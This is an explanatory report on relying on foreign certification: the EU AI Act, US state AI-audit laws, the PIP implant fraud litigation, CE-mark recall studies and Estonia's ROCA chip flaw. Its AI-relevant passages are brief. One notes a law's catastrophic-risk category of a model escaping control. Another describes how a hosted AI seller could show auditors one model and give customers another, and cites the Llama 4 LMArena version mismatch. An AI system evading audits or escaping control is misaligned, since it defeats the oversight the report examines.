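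The CE mark in the hospital's folder in late 2026 therefore shows compliance with medical-device law alone. This may remain true for some time, because a system already on the market when the AI requirements take effect has to meet them only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Some of the people who will help to run the system doubt that the product route suits AI. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for DAkkS but write in their own names, mapped all the routes under Article 43 in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They point out that AI in a product counts as high-risk only if older product law already required a third-party assessment. They think this neglects risks specific to AI, and that some of the older procedures are poorly suited to assessing AI.

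Jacobs and colleagues also note that no assessment against the AI Act applies to vehicles, which are in a separate part of the Act's list of product laws. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to that part. So if the island's port buys a European crane with an AI safety system, its CE mark will be based on machinery law and is not proof of an assessment under Article 43.

After a substantial modification, the provider must repeat the assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for AI in products and up to four for Annex III systems.

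A certifier in a small state outside the EU will rarely be able to issue these certificates itself. Under *Article 39*, as published by the European Commission, a body from a non-EU country can act as a notified body only if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's conditions or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The EU has long had such agreements for other products with countries including Australia, Canada and Japan. A small state could ask for one, but it would also need a certifier with the required expertise. Malta, Cyprus and Estonia, as EU members, can designate their own notified bodies.

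Article 39 also covers only who may assess systems for the European market. It gives a country that accepts a European certificate no right to see the notified body's file or to be told when the body withdraws the certificate.

### Independent audits in the United States

The triage tool may also depend on another company's general-purpose model, which the tool's seller cannot fully inspect. Most of the new American laws on independent assessment concern such models and their developers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists enacted laws in California, Connecticut, Illinois and Virginia, though Virginia's only commissions a study. The bodies meant to do the assessing are often called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

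Only Illinois makes an audit compulsory. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement covers only the largest AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. A developer that fails to do this risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation.

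As in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, much of the auditor's work is checking whether the company follows its own rules. Each developer writes a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A triage tool that delayed care for dozens of heart-attack patients over a year would not meet this definition.

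The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text, requires a developer to give auditors all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted copies of what it publishes. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises. It pays the auditors, but their fee cannot depend on the result of the audit.

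California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates the auditors and places no duty on developers. GovBuddy, a legislation-tracking site, carries the text on its page *SB 813* (2026). By 1 January 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. Applicants will have to describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. No company has to hire an IVO, and the agency must state prominently on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not as conclusive.

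Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a smaller experiment that runs from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant proposes which harms it will check for, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, so two approved bodies could apply different pass marks to the same model. An IVO must have procedures to reassess a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it.

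The Connecticut General Assembly also let the department remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to check for, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. A developer can use its verification as evidence when sued for injury or property damage, but not when the state takes action against it.

These laws don't specify how confident an auditor must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. The levels are intended for audits of frontier developers, whose models are at most a year behind the best available.

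Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3 they would take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

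Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, with yearly visits, so it can be much further out of date. The comparison is inexact because the certificate covers procedures, which change more slowly than software, but changes to the software still affect a hospital that uses it.

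Illinois developers must publish a redacted audit report and a summary on their websites within 30 days of receiving the report. From 2028, an official in Barbados will be able to read about the company behind a model as easily as one in Chicago. But buyers in small states will get no rights under the Illinois law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce.

A seller could present verification by a Californian IVO to a small state, just as it could present an ISO certificate. California's name might then impress a purchasing officer who has not seen the notice that California endorses no AI system. The advantage that Connecticut offers developers in court would not help a patient who sued in their own country. The assurance levels are only a proposal, and none of the three state laws mentions them.

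### The triage tool

By the end of 2028, the island hospital could have on file an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an EU certificate covering the AI Act's requirements, and an Illinois audit report on the developer of the underlying model, and still not know how often the tool is wrong about the hospital's patients.

The EU assessment comes closest to an answer. Under the AI Act, a provider must consider where and in what circumstances it intends people to use the system when choosing data, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. But if the seller designed the tool for hospitals in Germany and France, the notified body will look for data that suit patients there. Diabetes can make a heart attack less painful and harder to recognise. If diabetes is much more common on the island than in the test records, the tool might miss more heart attacks there than the instructions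 suggest. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to another population, jurisdiction or way of working. They want IVOs to examine AI where people actually use it, and say that present laws lead towards questions that matter to developers.

An update would raise the same question. An ISO auditor might sample the seller's record of the change at the next yearly visit. A European provider must arrange a new assessment after a substantial modification, but the provider itself initially decides whether a change is substantial, and a smaller change may still alter the ranking of some patients. The company behind the general-purpose model could also release a new version, which would change the tool's behaviour without any decision by the triage seller. None of these cases requires anyone to run the island's old patient records through the new version and compare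 the rankings.

The hospital would also have little evidence of how well the tool handles local languages. EU medical device law has language rules, but they cover labels and instructions, which a manufacturer can translate without testing whether the software understands its users. The engrossed Illinois bill would require a developer to publish a list of the languages its model supports. Even if the list included Haitian Creole, it would not show how many mistakes the model makes when a patient describes chest pain in Creole.

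## What happened when countries relied on foreign medical-device certificates?

Countries far outside Europe have accepted the CE mark on medical devices since the 1990s, and hospitals there have relied on it when buying them. Some of those devices failed, and courts then had to decide what the certifier should have noticed.

### How a device gets its CE mark

EU law sorts devices by risk, from class I to class III. Makers of simple class I devices, such as walking sticks, assess their own products. The maker of a riskier device hires a certification body, called a notified body, from any EU country. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reads technical files, usually for a sample of products. For a class III device, such as a heart valve, it also examines the design file. Once the notified body issues its certificates, the maker can sell the device throughout the EU. Health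 ministries do not normally approve the device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a public agency, decides on high-risk devices itself.

A country outside the EU can use a notified body's assessment free of charge because the device's maker has already paid for it. The device is also on sale in some of the world's richest health systems. Some governments recognise the CE mark in their rules. Singapore's regulator counts a European notified body's certificate among the approvals that qualify a device for its shorter registration route. Elsewhere, an importer may only need to show the certificate.

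*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites a 2023 study concluding that CE certification shows compliance with EU law but does not guarantee that a device works.

### The PIP implants

The best-known failure of the system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP exported about 80% of its production, according to *PIP breast implants* (2021), a report by the German broadcaster DW.

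PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a private company based in Cologne. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. Once the EU moved breast implants into class III, PIP also had to submit its design file. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV Rheinland issued a certificate 19 days later. The file listed the filling as a silicone gel from the American company NuSil.

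According to its press release *PIP breast implants* (2023), TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality management system, as EU rules required for this type of device. It audited PIP's procedures and reviewed a design file describing the implant, but it never tested an implant or examined what was inside one.

From October 2002 PIP filled many implants with its own cheaper gel, which was not authorised for medical use. The auditors announced their visits in advance, and employees hid the gel before they arrived. PIP also deleted its purchases of unauthorised gel from its computer records and gave the auditors design, batch and production documents that described the NuSil product.

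But PIP did not alter its records of purchases from NuSil. They showed that it bought none of the approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the certified implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department in audits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of them told criminal investigators that the supply of raw materials was one of the first things they looked at.

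TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials, including other NuSil products, and made implants with other fillings. An auditor would have had to separate these and allow for old stock and cancelled orders, which TÜV Rheinland said made sense only if the auditor already had reason to suspect fraud.

The appeal court whose decision the Cour de cassation was reviewing had noted other warnings. The American authorities refused to authorise PIP's silicone implants in May 2000, and the implants were under suspicion in France from that December until the following April. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had told it of the American decision and that the rules did not entitle it to receive incident reports. Regulators received the reports of ruptures but left routine factory audits to the certifier, which did not receive those reports.

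Doctors eventually noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. France's medical-products regulator inspected the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the unauthorised gel. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March, and TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates. The French health ministry and several foreign authorities advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution. In December 2013 a criminal court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, and four other managers of fraud.

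Estimates of the number of women affected range from about 300,000, in DW's 2021 report, to more than 500,000, in DW's earlier *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants*. Both put the number of countries at up to 65. The estimates probably vary so widely because few countries kept a register of who had received which implant. The only figures by country are 60,000 women in Colombia and 47,000 in the United Kingdom, from *Thousands of breast implant victims will get payouts after court ruling*, an unsigned copy of a 2021 newspaper article.

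The distributors who later sued TÜV Rheinland came from Bulgaria, Brazil, Italy, Syria, Mexico and Romania. DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013) quotes a 2012 complaint by an official of an Italian association of aesthetic doctors: "We were tricked by a product that carried the CE label". Italian surgeons worked under the same EU law as the certifier, but Syrian clinics did not, and Syria's government could not order TÜV Rheinland to do anything. But any health ministry could have asked PIP whether another country had refused its implants, and after May 2000 the truthful answer was yes.

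### Who had to pay

PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance covered harm only to women who had their operations in mainland France or Monaco. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that an appeal court therefore rejected claims against the insurer from two women operated on in Italy and Canada. For women who had their operations elsewhere, the certifier was the obvious company to sue.

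| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland is liable to about 1,600 women and six distributors |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Reverses the 2013 decision |
| January 2017 | Commercial court, Toulon | TÜV Rheinland is liable to a much larger second group |
| February 2017 | Court of Justice of the EU | Defines a notified body's duties (*Schmitt*) |
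| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Rejects the claim in *Schmitt* |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation, France | Annuls the 2015 reversal |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Upholds liability to the second group |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | Upholds liability to the first group, for a limited period |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, France | Confirms the certifier's fault and sends the question of its extent to Lyon |

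In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. According to Brick Court Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, she argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that it was using the wrong silicone. The German court put the central legal question to the EU's highest court, asking what the 1993 directive on medical devices required a notified body to do.

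In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the maker's business records. But it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if there is evidence that a device may not comply. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect the people who end up with the device. That did not by itself entitle Schmitt to compensation, because the directive left liability to national law, as the law firm Bristows explains.

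National courts then applied the same rule but reached opposite results. German judges accepted that a certifier could rely on the maker's data, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty breast implants*. French judges considered what the certifier had already seen. TÜV Rheinland's subsidiary said it had checked PIP's raw-material records, and the Cour de cassation found that this called for further investigation, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), a law firm's summary. In 2023 the same court agreed that a year with 20,000 implants and no approved gel was an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

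The French reasoning seems stronger on these facts, because the evidence was in a department that the auditors had visited. But most courts have sided with the certifier. TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour and says that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims. It also points out that the French criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

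Even in France, many women could not use the ruling. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), a press release, states that the court admitted 13,456 claimants and turned away 6,205 whose documents did not prove that they had the implant model TÜV Rheinland had certified. The Paris court held the certifier responsible only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, which excluded several hundred women, including Colombians, Venezuelans and Britons. The Cour de cassation later overturned that limit and a Versailles decision against more than 200 women living in Sweden.

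It also overturned part of the Aix ruling. The appeal judges had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for the CE mark on the implants from April 2001. But the fraud began in late 2002, and the judges themselves found that the auditors should have spotted it at their November 2004 audit. If the Lyon court starts the certifier's liability at that audit, a woman who received implants in 2003 may get nothing from TÜV Rheinland, even if her implants contain the same gel as later ones.

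Payments have been small and slow. The first group of women received provisional payments of €3,000 each, which they had to repay after the 2015 reversal. The larger group also won provisional payments of €3,000 each. In early 2023, almost thirteen years after the inspection, the Aix court made individual awards to 13 women, averaging €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

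In two rulings in January and June 2024, the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced or better-targeted inspections (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025). The guide's next edition, Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), still cites both rulings. The women's lawyers and TÜV Rheinland can each appeal whatever the Lyon court decides in the cases it received in 2023.

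In a further action at Toulon, about 10,000 women sued, all but six of them from outside France, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. They needed French lawyers willing to organise thousands of claims. Ten patients harmed by a faulty triage tool on an island would probably find it harder to get such help.

### Did European approval let more faulty devices through?

The PIP case was a fraud, so it shows little about how well the CE system dealt with honest companies. A 2016 cohort study in the *BMJ* by Thomas Hwang and colleagues addressed this more directly. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched public databases for later safety alerts and recalls. Of the 309 devices, 232 reached the EU market first, including about a hundred that had no American approval, and 77 were approved first in the United States.

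Regulators or makers issued an alert or recall for 27% of the devices approved first in the EU, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After adjustment for differences between the devices, the EU-first group had an estimated 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls at any given time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

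Alerts are an imperfect measure of harm, because a maker that looks harder for faults will issue more alerts. Companies may also have taken their riskiest inventions to Europe first because approval there was quicker. The sample predates the reforms that followed PIP. The American system also has weaknesses. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device registries, notes that one common American route to market requires only "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale.

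*Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) examined 27 CE-marked devices that Austrian assessors had reviewed before deciding whether the health system should pay for them. European authorisation came three to seven years before American authorisation, and only seven of the 27 had American approval. A country that relied on the CE mark alone would therefore have been among the first to try many of these devices on patients, perhaps without knowing it.

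Wild and colleagues used the Austrian assessments because they could not find out what clinical data the notified bodies had seen. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that a British research team asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for details such as the name of the approving body and the clinical data behind the approval. Four supplied them. In an email reproduced in the scoping review, one notified body explained that it works for the manufacturer and "sees the clinical data as being commercially sensitive". An official in a small state outside the EU therefore had little chance of seeing the data.

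### The Implant Files

In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices. It involved 250 journalists from 59 media organisations, according to *Scandale des implants*, an article by a Belgian lawyer (Wery, 2018).

Much of the coverage concerned Europe and the United States, but the journalists also found that many governments elsewhere had little device regulation of their own and treated European or American approval as enough. When a company withdrew a device or issued a warning in one country, patients and hospitals elsewhere did not always hear of it, and sometimes the device stayed on sale there. ICIJ collected recalls and safety notices from several countries into one public database, because no health authority had done so.

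This failure differs from PIP because it can happen even when a notified body assesses a device properly and the maker later finds a fault and reports it in Germany, as the law requires. The relying country has accepted the original approval but has no arrangement for receiving later fault reports. Journalists are good at finding cases like this but do not usually measure how common they are, so the Implant Files do not show how many recalled devices are in the country's hospitals. The health minister cannot find out either without a list of what the hospitals have bought.

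### Fewer and stricter certifiers

The EU tightened control of notified bodies in 2013. Until then each member state had supervised its own, and some were much stricter than others. Experts from the European Commission and other member states began to inspect notified bodies jointly with the national authority. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits of device makers, which TÜV Rheinland had not done at PIP. The number of notified bodies for devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years, as some lost their designation and others gave up the work.

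A new Regulation followed in 2017 and took effect in May 2021. It requires stronger clinical evidence, an unannounced audit of each maker at least once every five years, and a public summary of safety and performance for implants and class III devices. Every notified body had to apply for designation again. Only about twenty had succeeded when the rules took effect, and they had to review new applications for thousands of already certified products.

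In *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, Gemmell (2026), who heads regulatory affairs at a Scottish health-innovation company, blames a shortage of notified bodies for backlogs, unpredictable delays and high costs. In 2023 the EU gave makers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on risk, to move to the new rules. A CE-marked device that a hospital outside Europe receives in 2026 may therefore have a certificate issued under the 1993 directive, the same law that applied to PIP. The hospital can easily check this, because the certificate shows its date and legal basis.

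The Commission proposed another revision on 16 December 2025. Its main changes include looser classification of some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification and more predictable timetables for notified bodies, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved the proposal with some additions, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Trevino wrote in September 2026 that the chance to influence the text would close that autumn.

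The notified bodies objected to the proposal in a July 2026 open letter, summarised in TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. They warned that it would largely abolish unannounced audits, and that authorities would often learn of a fault only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt. TÜV-Verband represents certifiers that earn money from audits, including TÜV Rheinland, and its statement mentions a danger to their economic basis. The warning still deserves attention, because French courts said unannounced audits would have exposed PIP.

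TÜV-Verband also insists that the AI Act must apply to medical devices. The Commission's proposal would move them to the same part of the Act's list as vehicles, where the Act's own assessment does not apply. If that becomes law, a notified body will no longer have to check a triage tool against the AI Act, and the island hospital will lose the most thorough assessment it could have expected from Europe.

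Some of the information problems behind PIP also remain. In 2026 a trade group for notified bodies was still asking European authorities for access to Eudamed, the EU's device database, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

### What Switzerland lost

Switzerland had a much better arrangement than most countries outside the EU. Under a mutual recognition agreement in force since 2002, Switzerland and the EU accepted each other's certificates for medical devices and many other products. The EU declined to update the agreement's device provisions to match the 2017 Regulation while a broader treaty on its relations with Switzerland remained unsettled. The Swiss government broke off the treaty talks on 26 May 2021, the day the Regulation took effect.

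Swiss device makers immediately had to appoint a representative in the EU and change their labels, as an American company would. Switzerland's notified body for devices lost its EU status. Swissmedic, the national regulator, lost access to Eudamed and its place in joint surveillance of the European market.

Switzerland went on accepting devices with a CE mark from an EU notified body, but it took years to replace the cooperation with European regulators. Foreign makers now need an authorised representative in Switzerland, who shares legal responsibility for the device. Importers must register, and serious incidents in Switzerland are reported to Swissmedic, the national regulator. Swissmedic has also built its own database, swissdamed, to record companies and products that it could previously have looked up with its European partners.

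Switzerland has about nine million people and a large device industry, so it could pay for its own measures. Most small states have always been in the position Switzerland was in in 2021, where devices carry the mark but the state has no share in the information about them. Requiring a local representative is probably the cheapest Swiss measure to copy. It costs the government little and gives a hospital someone its own courts can reach, although a seller may decide that a very small market is not worth the trouble.

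### Implants and software

PIP's deception depended on its product being physical, because each implant had to be filled and the gel could differ from one to the next. Copies of a program are identical. If the seller published a digital fingerprint of a triage tool's files and the certificate referred to it, a hospital that installed the tool on its own computers could confirm in seconds that it had the version the notified body assessed.

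The check fails if the tool runs on the seller's servers, because the hospital sends in a patient's details and gets back a ranking without seeing which version produced it. A dishonest seller could show auditors one model and give customers another, without having to hide drums of gel as PIP did. Something similar happened in April 2025, though no certifier was involved. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, differed from the one it released. An auditor could guard against this by sending test cases through an ordinary customer's account without telling the seller. But the yearly visits behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are normally by appointment, as PIP's audits were.

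A cautious country can wait a few years, watch for alerts in larger markets and then buy the devices with a good record. This works fairly well for implants, because an implant that did well from 2020 to 2025 is still the same product. It works less well for software that changes after sale. If the seller of a triage tool has updated it twenty times since 2020, its early record is weak evidence about the current version. Faulty software is easier to withdraw, though. Women with PIP implants needed surgery to remove them, whereas a hospital can turn off a triage tool in minutes, provided that someone tells it to and its staff can still rank patients themselves.

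The Aix court's decision to turn away 6,205 women suggests a precaution that takes almost no effort. The hospital could record the program's version number beside each patient's ranking, so that someone the tool had harmed could show whether a certificate covered it that day. An implant stays in the body, so a surgeon can sometimes identify it years later, but an old version of a hosted program may exist only on the seller's servers, or nowhere.

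PIP's implants contained the same gel in Bogotá as in Marseille, so the French inspection was useful to women in every country where PIP had sold them. But if an AI fault affects only Creole speakers, hospitals in Germany will have nothing to report, and no foreign regulator will alert the island.

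## What happened when countries relied on foreign cybersecurity certificates?

TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's implants, is a private company, but a government agency usually certifies security chips, and other governments agree in advance to accept its certificates. Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, relied on such certificates for its national identity card. In November 2017 its government suspended the digital functions of about 760,000 cards because of a flaw in a certified chip.

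### How the Common Criteria work

The Common Criteria are international rules for evaluating the security of computer products, such as smart-card chips and firewalls. According to lecture notes from Wrocław University of Science and Technology, buyers need them because a security product is too complicated for its users to judge, and a single error can make it useless.

An evaluation starts when the product's maker writes a "security target", which defines which parts of the product the evaluation covers, which attacks they should resist and how. The target often follows a protection profile, a template of what customers need from that type of product. A licensed laboratory then tests the product and studies its design. A national agency supervises the laboratory, checks its conclusions and issues a certificate with a public report.

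A product's maker writes its security target and can therefore leave out crucial parts of the product, as Matyáš points out in *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification*, a presentation from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. Each certificate also has an Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) from 1 to 7, which shows how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a product with few protections can have a high level. According to Matyáš, an evaluation costs more than $100,000 and takes more than three months.

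The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, signed in 2000, lets countries accept each other's certificates. Some members, such as Germany and France, issue certificates, while others, called consuming members, only accept them. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British certifier of that name) listed 26 member countries (BSI, 2012). Even the smallest, New Zealand, had more than four million people.

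The arrangement did not cover the highest evaluation levels. Its limit at the time was EAL 4, and Matyáš gives the later limit as EAL 2. A second agreement, among ten European countries, covered smart cards at every level. France's cybersecurity agency listed the members of both groups in a report on the software platform of a smart card (ANSSI, 2013), and Estonia was in neither. Estonia could still buy a certified card, but it could not vote on the rules or take part in the members' checks on each other's agencies.

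Within the EU, a common scheme called EUCC has been replacing national certification schemes since February 2025. It uses the same evaluation method as they do and issues certificates at two levels, "substantial" and "high". Certificate holders must look for new vulnerabilities and report them to the certifier, a duty that would have mattered to Estonia in 2017. A country outside the EU can accept EUCC certificates, but it needs an agreement with the EU before the EU will recognise its own.

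### A shortcut in the chip

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to public services, sign contracts and vote online. The card's chip holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign on the owner's behalf. Anyone can look up the matching public key in a directory. These cards used RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two very large prime numbers. Someone who could find those primes from the product could work out the private key and sign as the cardholder.

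Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip, which has to pick a number, test it and often start again. Infineon, the German company that made the chip, saved time by building each candidate from a formula. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, an account by an Estonian security company, describes it:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701, and the chip chose k and a at random. A number built this way is never divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip spent less time testing bad candidates. But M takes up 971 of the prime's 1,024 bits, which leaves only about 53 for k, and a gives only about 2^254 different results. The chip therefore chose from a tiny fraction of the primes of that length. Its public keys also left recognizable remainders when divided by small primes.

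A method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can recover both primes from partial knowledge of one. The formula meant that an attacker needed only to guess a, but 2^254 guesses were far too many to try. Researchers, many of them at Masaryk University, found that they could replace M with one of its divisors, which was still large enough for Coppersmith's method but left only about 2^34 (17 billion) guesses.

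Breaking one of the weak keys takes about 140 years on one virtual processor, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of machines. Svenda (2025), in *Breaking the Estonian ID*, gives a figure of more than six million billion years for a randomly built key of the same length. Matyáš estimates that breaking one weak key costs about $20,000 on rented computers, or $1,000 in electricity alone. The attacker needed only the public key, not the card or its PIN.

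The researchers had no access to Infineon's confidential designs. From 2014 they generated more than 60 million key pairs, using 22 software libraries and 16 types of smart card, and looked for patterns. They named the flaw ROCA, for "Return of the Coppersmith Attack".

### Who had certified the chip

The card had two certificates, one on top of the other. Matyáš identifies the French one as the certificate for Estonia's card.

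| Part | Agency and level | Laboratory | Treatment of key generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon chip and its RSA software | BSI (Germany), 2012, EAL 5 with additions | TÜV Informationstechnik | Part of the product, but BSI did not rate cryptographic strength |
| Software platform on the chip | ANSSI (France), 2013, EAL 5 with additions | Serma Technologies | Listed as a service, but ANSSI did not rate the cryptography |

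TÜV Informationstechnik belongs to the TÜV Nord group. Infineon sponsored the German evaluation. The French evaluators took its results into account and focused on whether the new software introduced weaknesses into an already certified chip. ANSSI therefore relied on BSI much as Estonia relied on both.

The German certificate covered key generation, because the evaluated product included the RSA software and BSI listed making key pairs among its functions. But BSI also wrote that it had not assessed the strength of the cryptographic algorithms, citing a clause in the law that governs the agency. ANSSI wrote that it had not rated the cryptographic mechanisms against its own technical rules, although the evaluation had found no design vulnerabilities at the level it was testing for.

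An Estonian official could have read both statements before ordering a card, but would have found it much harder to understand what they meant for key generation. BSI did give one practical warning, that 1,024-bit RSA keys offered too little protection against a strong attacker. A careful buyer would have chosen 2,048-bit keys, and Estonia's cards used them. The longer keys did not remove the weakness, because it was in how the chip generated the primes.

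The researchers explain the failure slightly differently. Matyáš says the certification process covered the source of random numbers and the use of the finished key, but left out the step in between, where the chip turns random numbers into primes. Svenda told The Parallax, in *Trying to secure the 21st century ID card*, that the laboratories knew how the keys were structured and "had just overlooked" that someone could exploit it. Svenda's account is more worrying for a small state, because it means well-qualified people saw the formula and did not recognise the danger. There is no suggestion that they skipped the work, which is what critics have alleged about SOC 2 reports sold through the start-up Delve.

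The French certificate was also getting old. In April 2015, about six months after Estonia began issuing the affected cards, ANSSI approved a small update to the paperwork, adding a second chip factory. ANSSI (2015) warned in its report that a certified product's resistance declines over time, and noted that nobody had analysed new attacks for the update. Estonia's newest cards therefore relied on an analysis from 2013 or earlier.

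### Seven months without a warning

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017. Matyáš gives the following dates.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| End of January | The researchers break 1,024-bit keys |
| 1 February | They notify Infineon |
| Mid-May | Infineon's customers begin contacting the researchers |
| 20 June | An Austrian incident report records the withdrawal of health-service certificates |
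| Late August | The researchers notice that Estonia is still issuing vulnerable keys |
| 30 August | They contact Estonia's computer emergency team |
| 5 September | Estonia announces the problem |
| 16 October | The researchers disclose the flaw and release a tool to detect it |

According to The Parallax, Estonia was the only final customer the researchers told directly, because they had seen new vulnerable keys appear in the country's directory. They might not have noticed if the directory had been private.

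The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), an official review, concludes that both international notification mechanisms and the vendors failed Estonia. The authority explains that those mechanisms are for incidents that have already caused harm, so they work badly for a weakness that nobody is known to have exploited. EU law did require reports of security breaches, but member states interpreted the duty differently. Austria's report could have alerted other countries, but it named a company other than Infineon and attributed the problem to an unspecified third-party failure.

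Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's former president, said neither Infineon nor Gemalto, which made the cards, had told Estonia about the flaw, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*. Gemalto replied that it normally used its own cryptographic software, that only one of its national identity-card customers used Infineon's, and that it had helped build the fix. Its published reply did not explain why Estonia had not heard earlier. Svenda told The Parallax that intermediate vendors had little motivation to tell the whole truth, because they hadn't introduced the flaw.

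BSI went on certifying products that contained the same version of the RSA software. One certificate, for a related Infineon chip, names that version in its title (BSI (2017)). It is dated 5 September 2017, the day of Estonia's announcement, according to *Comparing certificates*, a page from the sec-certs research database. A buyer would have had to read the conditions in the full report to learn whether it was safe to make keys with that software. The database lists an end date of 1 September 2019 for the 2012 certificate, nearly two years after the researchers made the flaw public (sec-certs).

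### What saved the Estonian cards

The government kept the cards working while its experts prepared a repair. Once it judged that the threat had become real, it suspended the certificates (digital records that link a public key to a person) of the affected cards, which were issued between 16 October 2014 and 26 October 2017. The cards remained valid for travel and for collecting prescriptions. About 35,000 people who needed their cards for work, including doctors and officials, could update them first (Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates*). The authorities knew of no identity theft.

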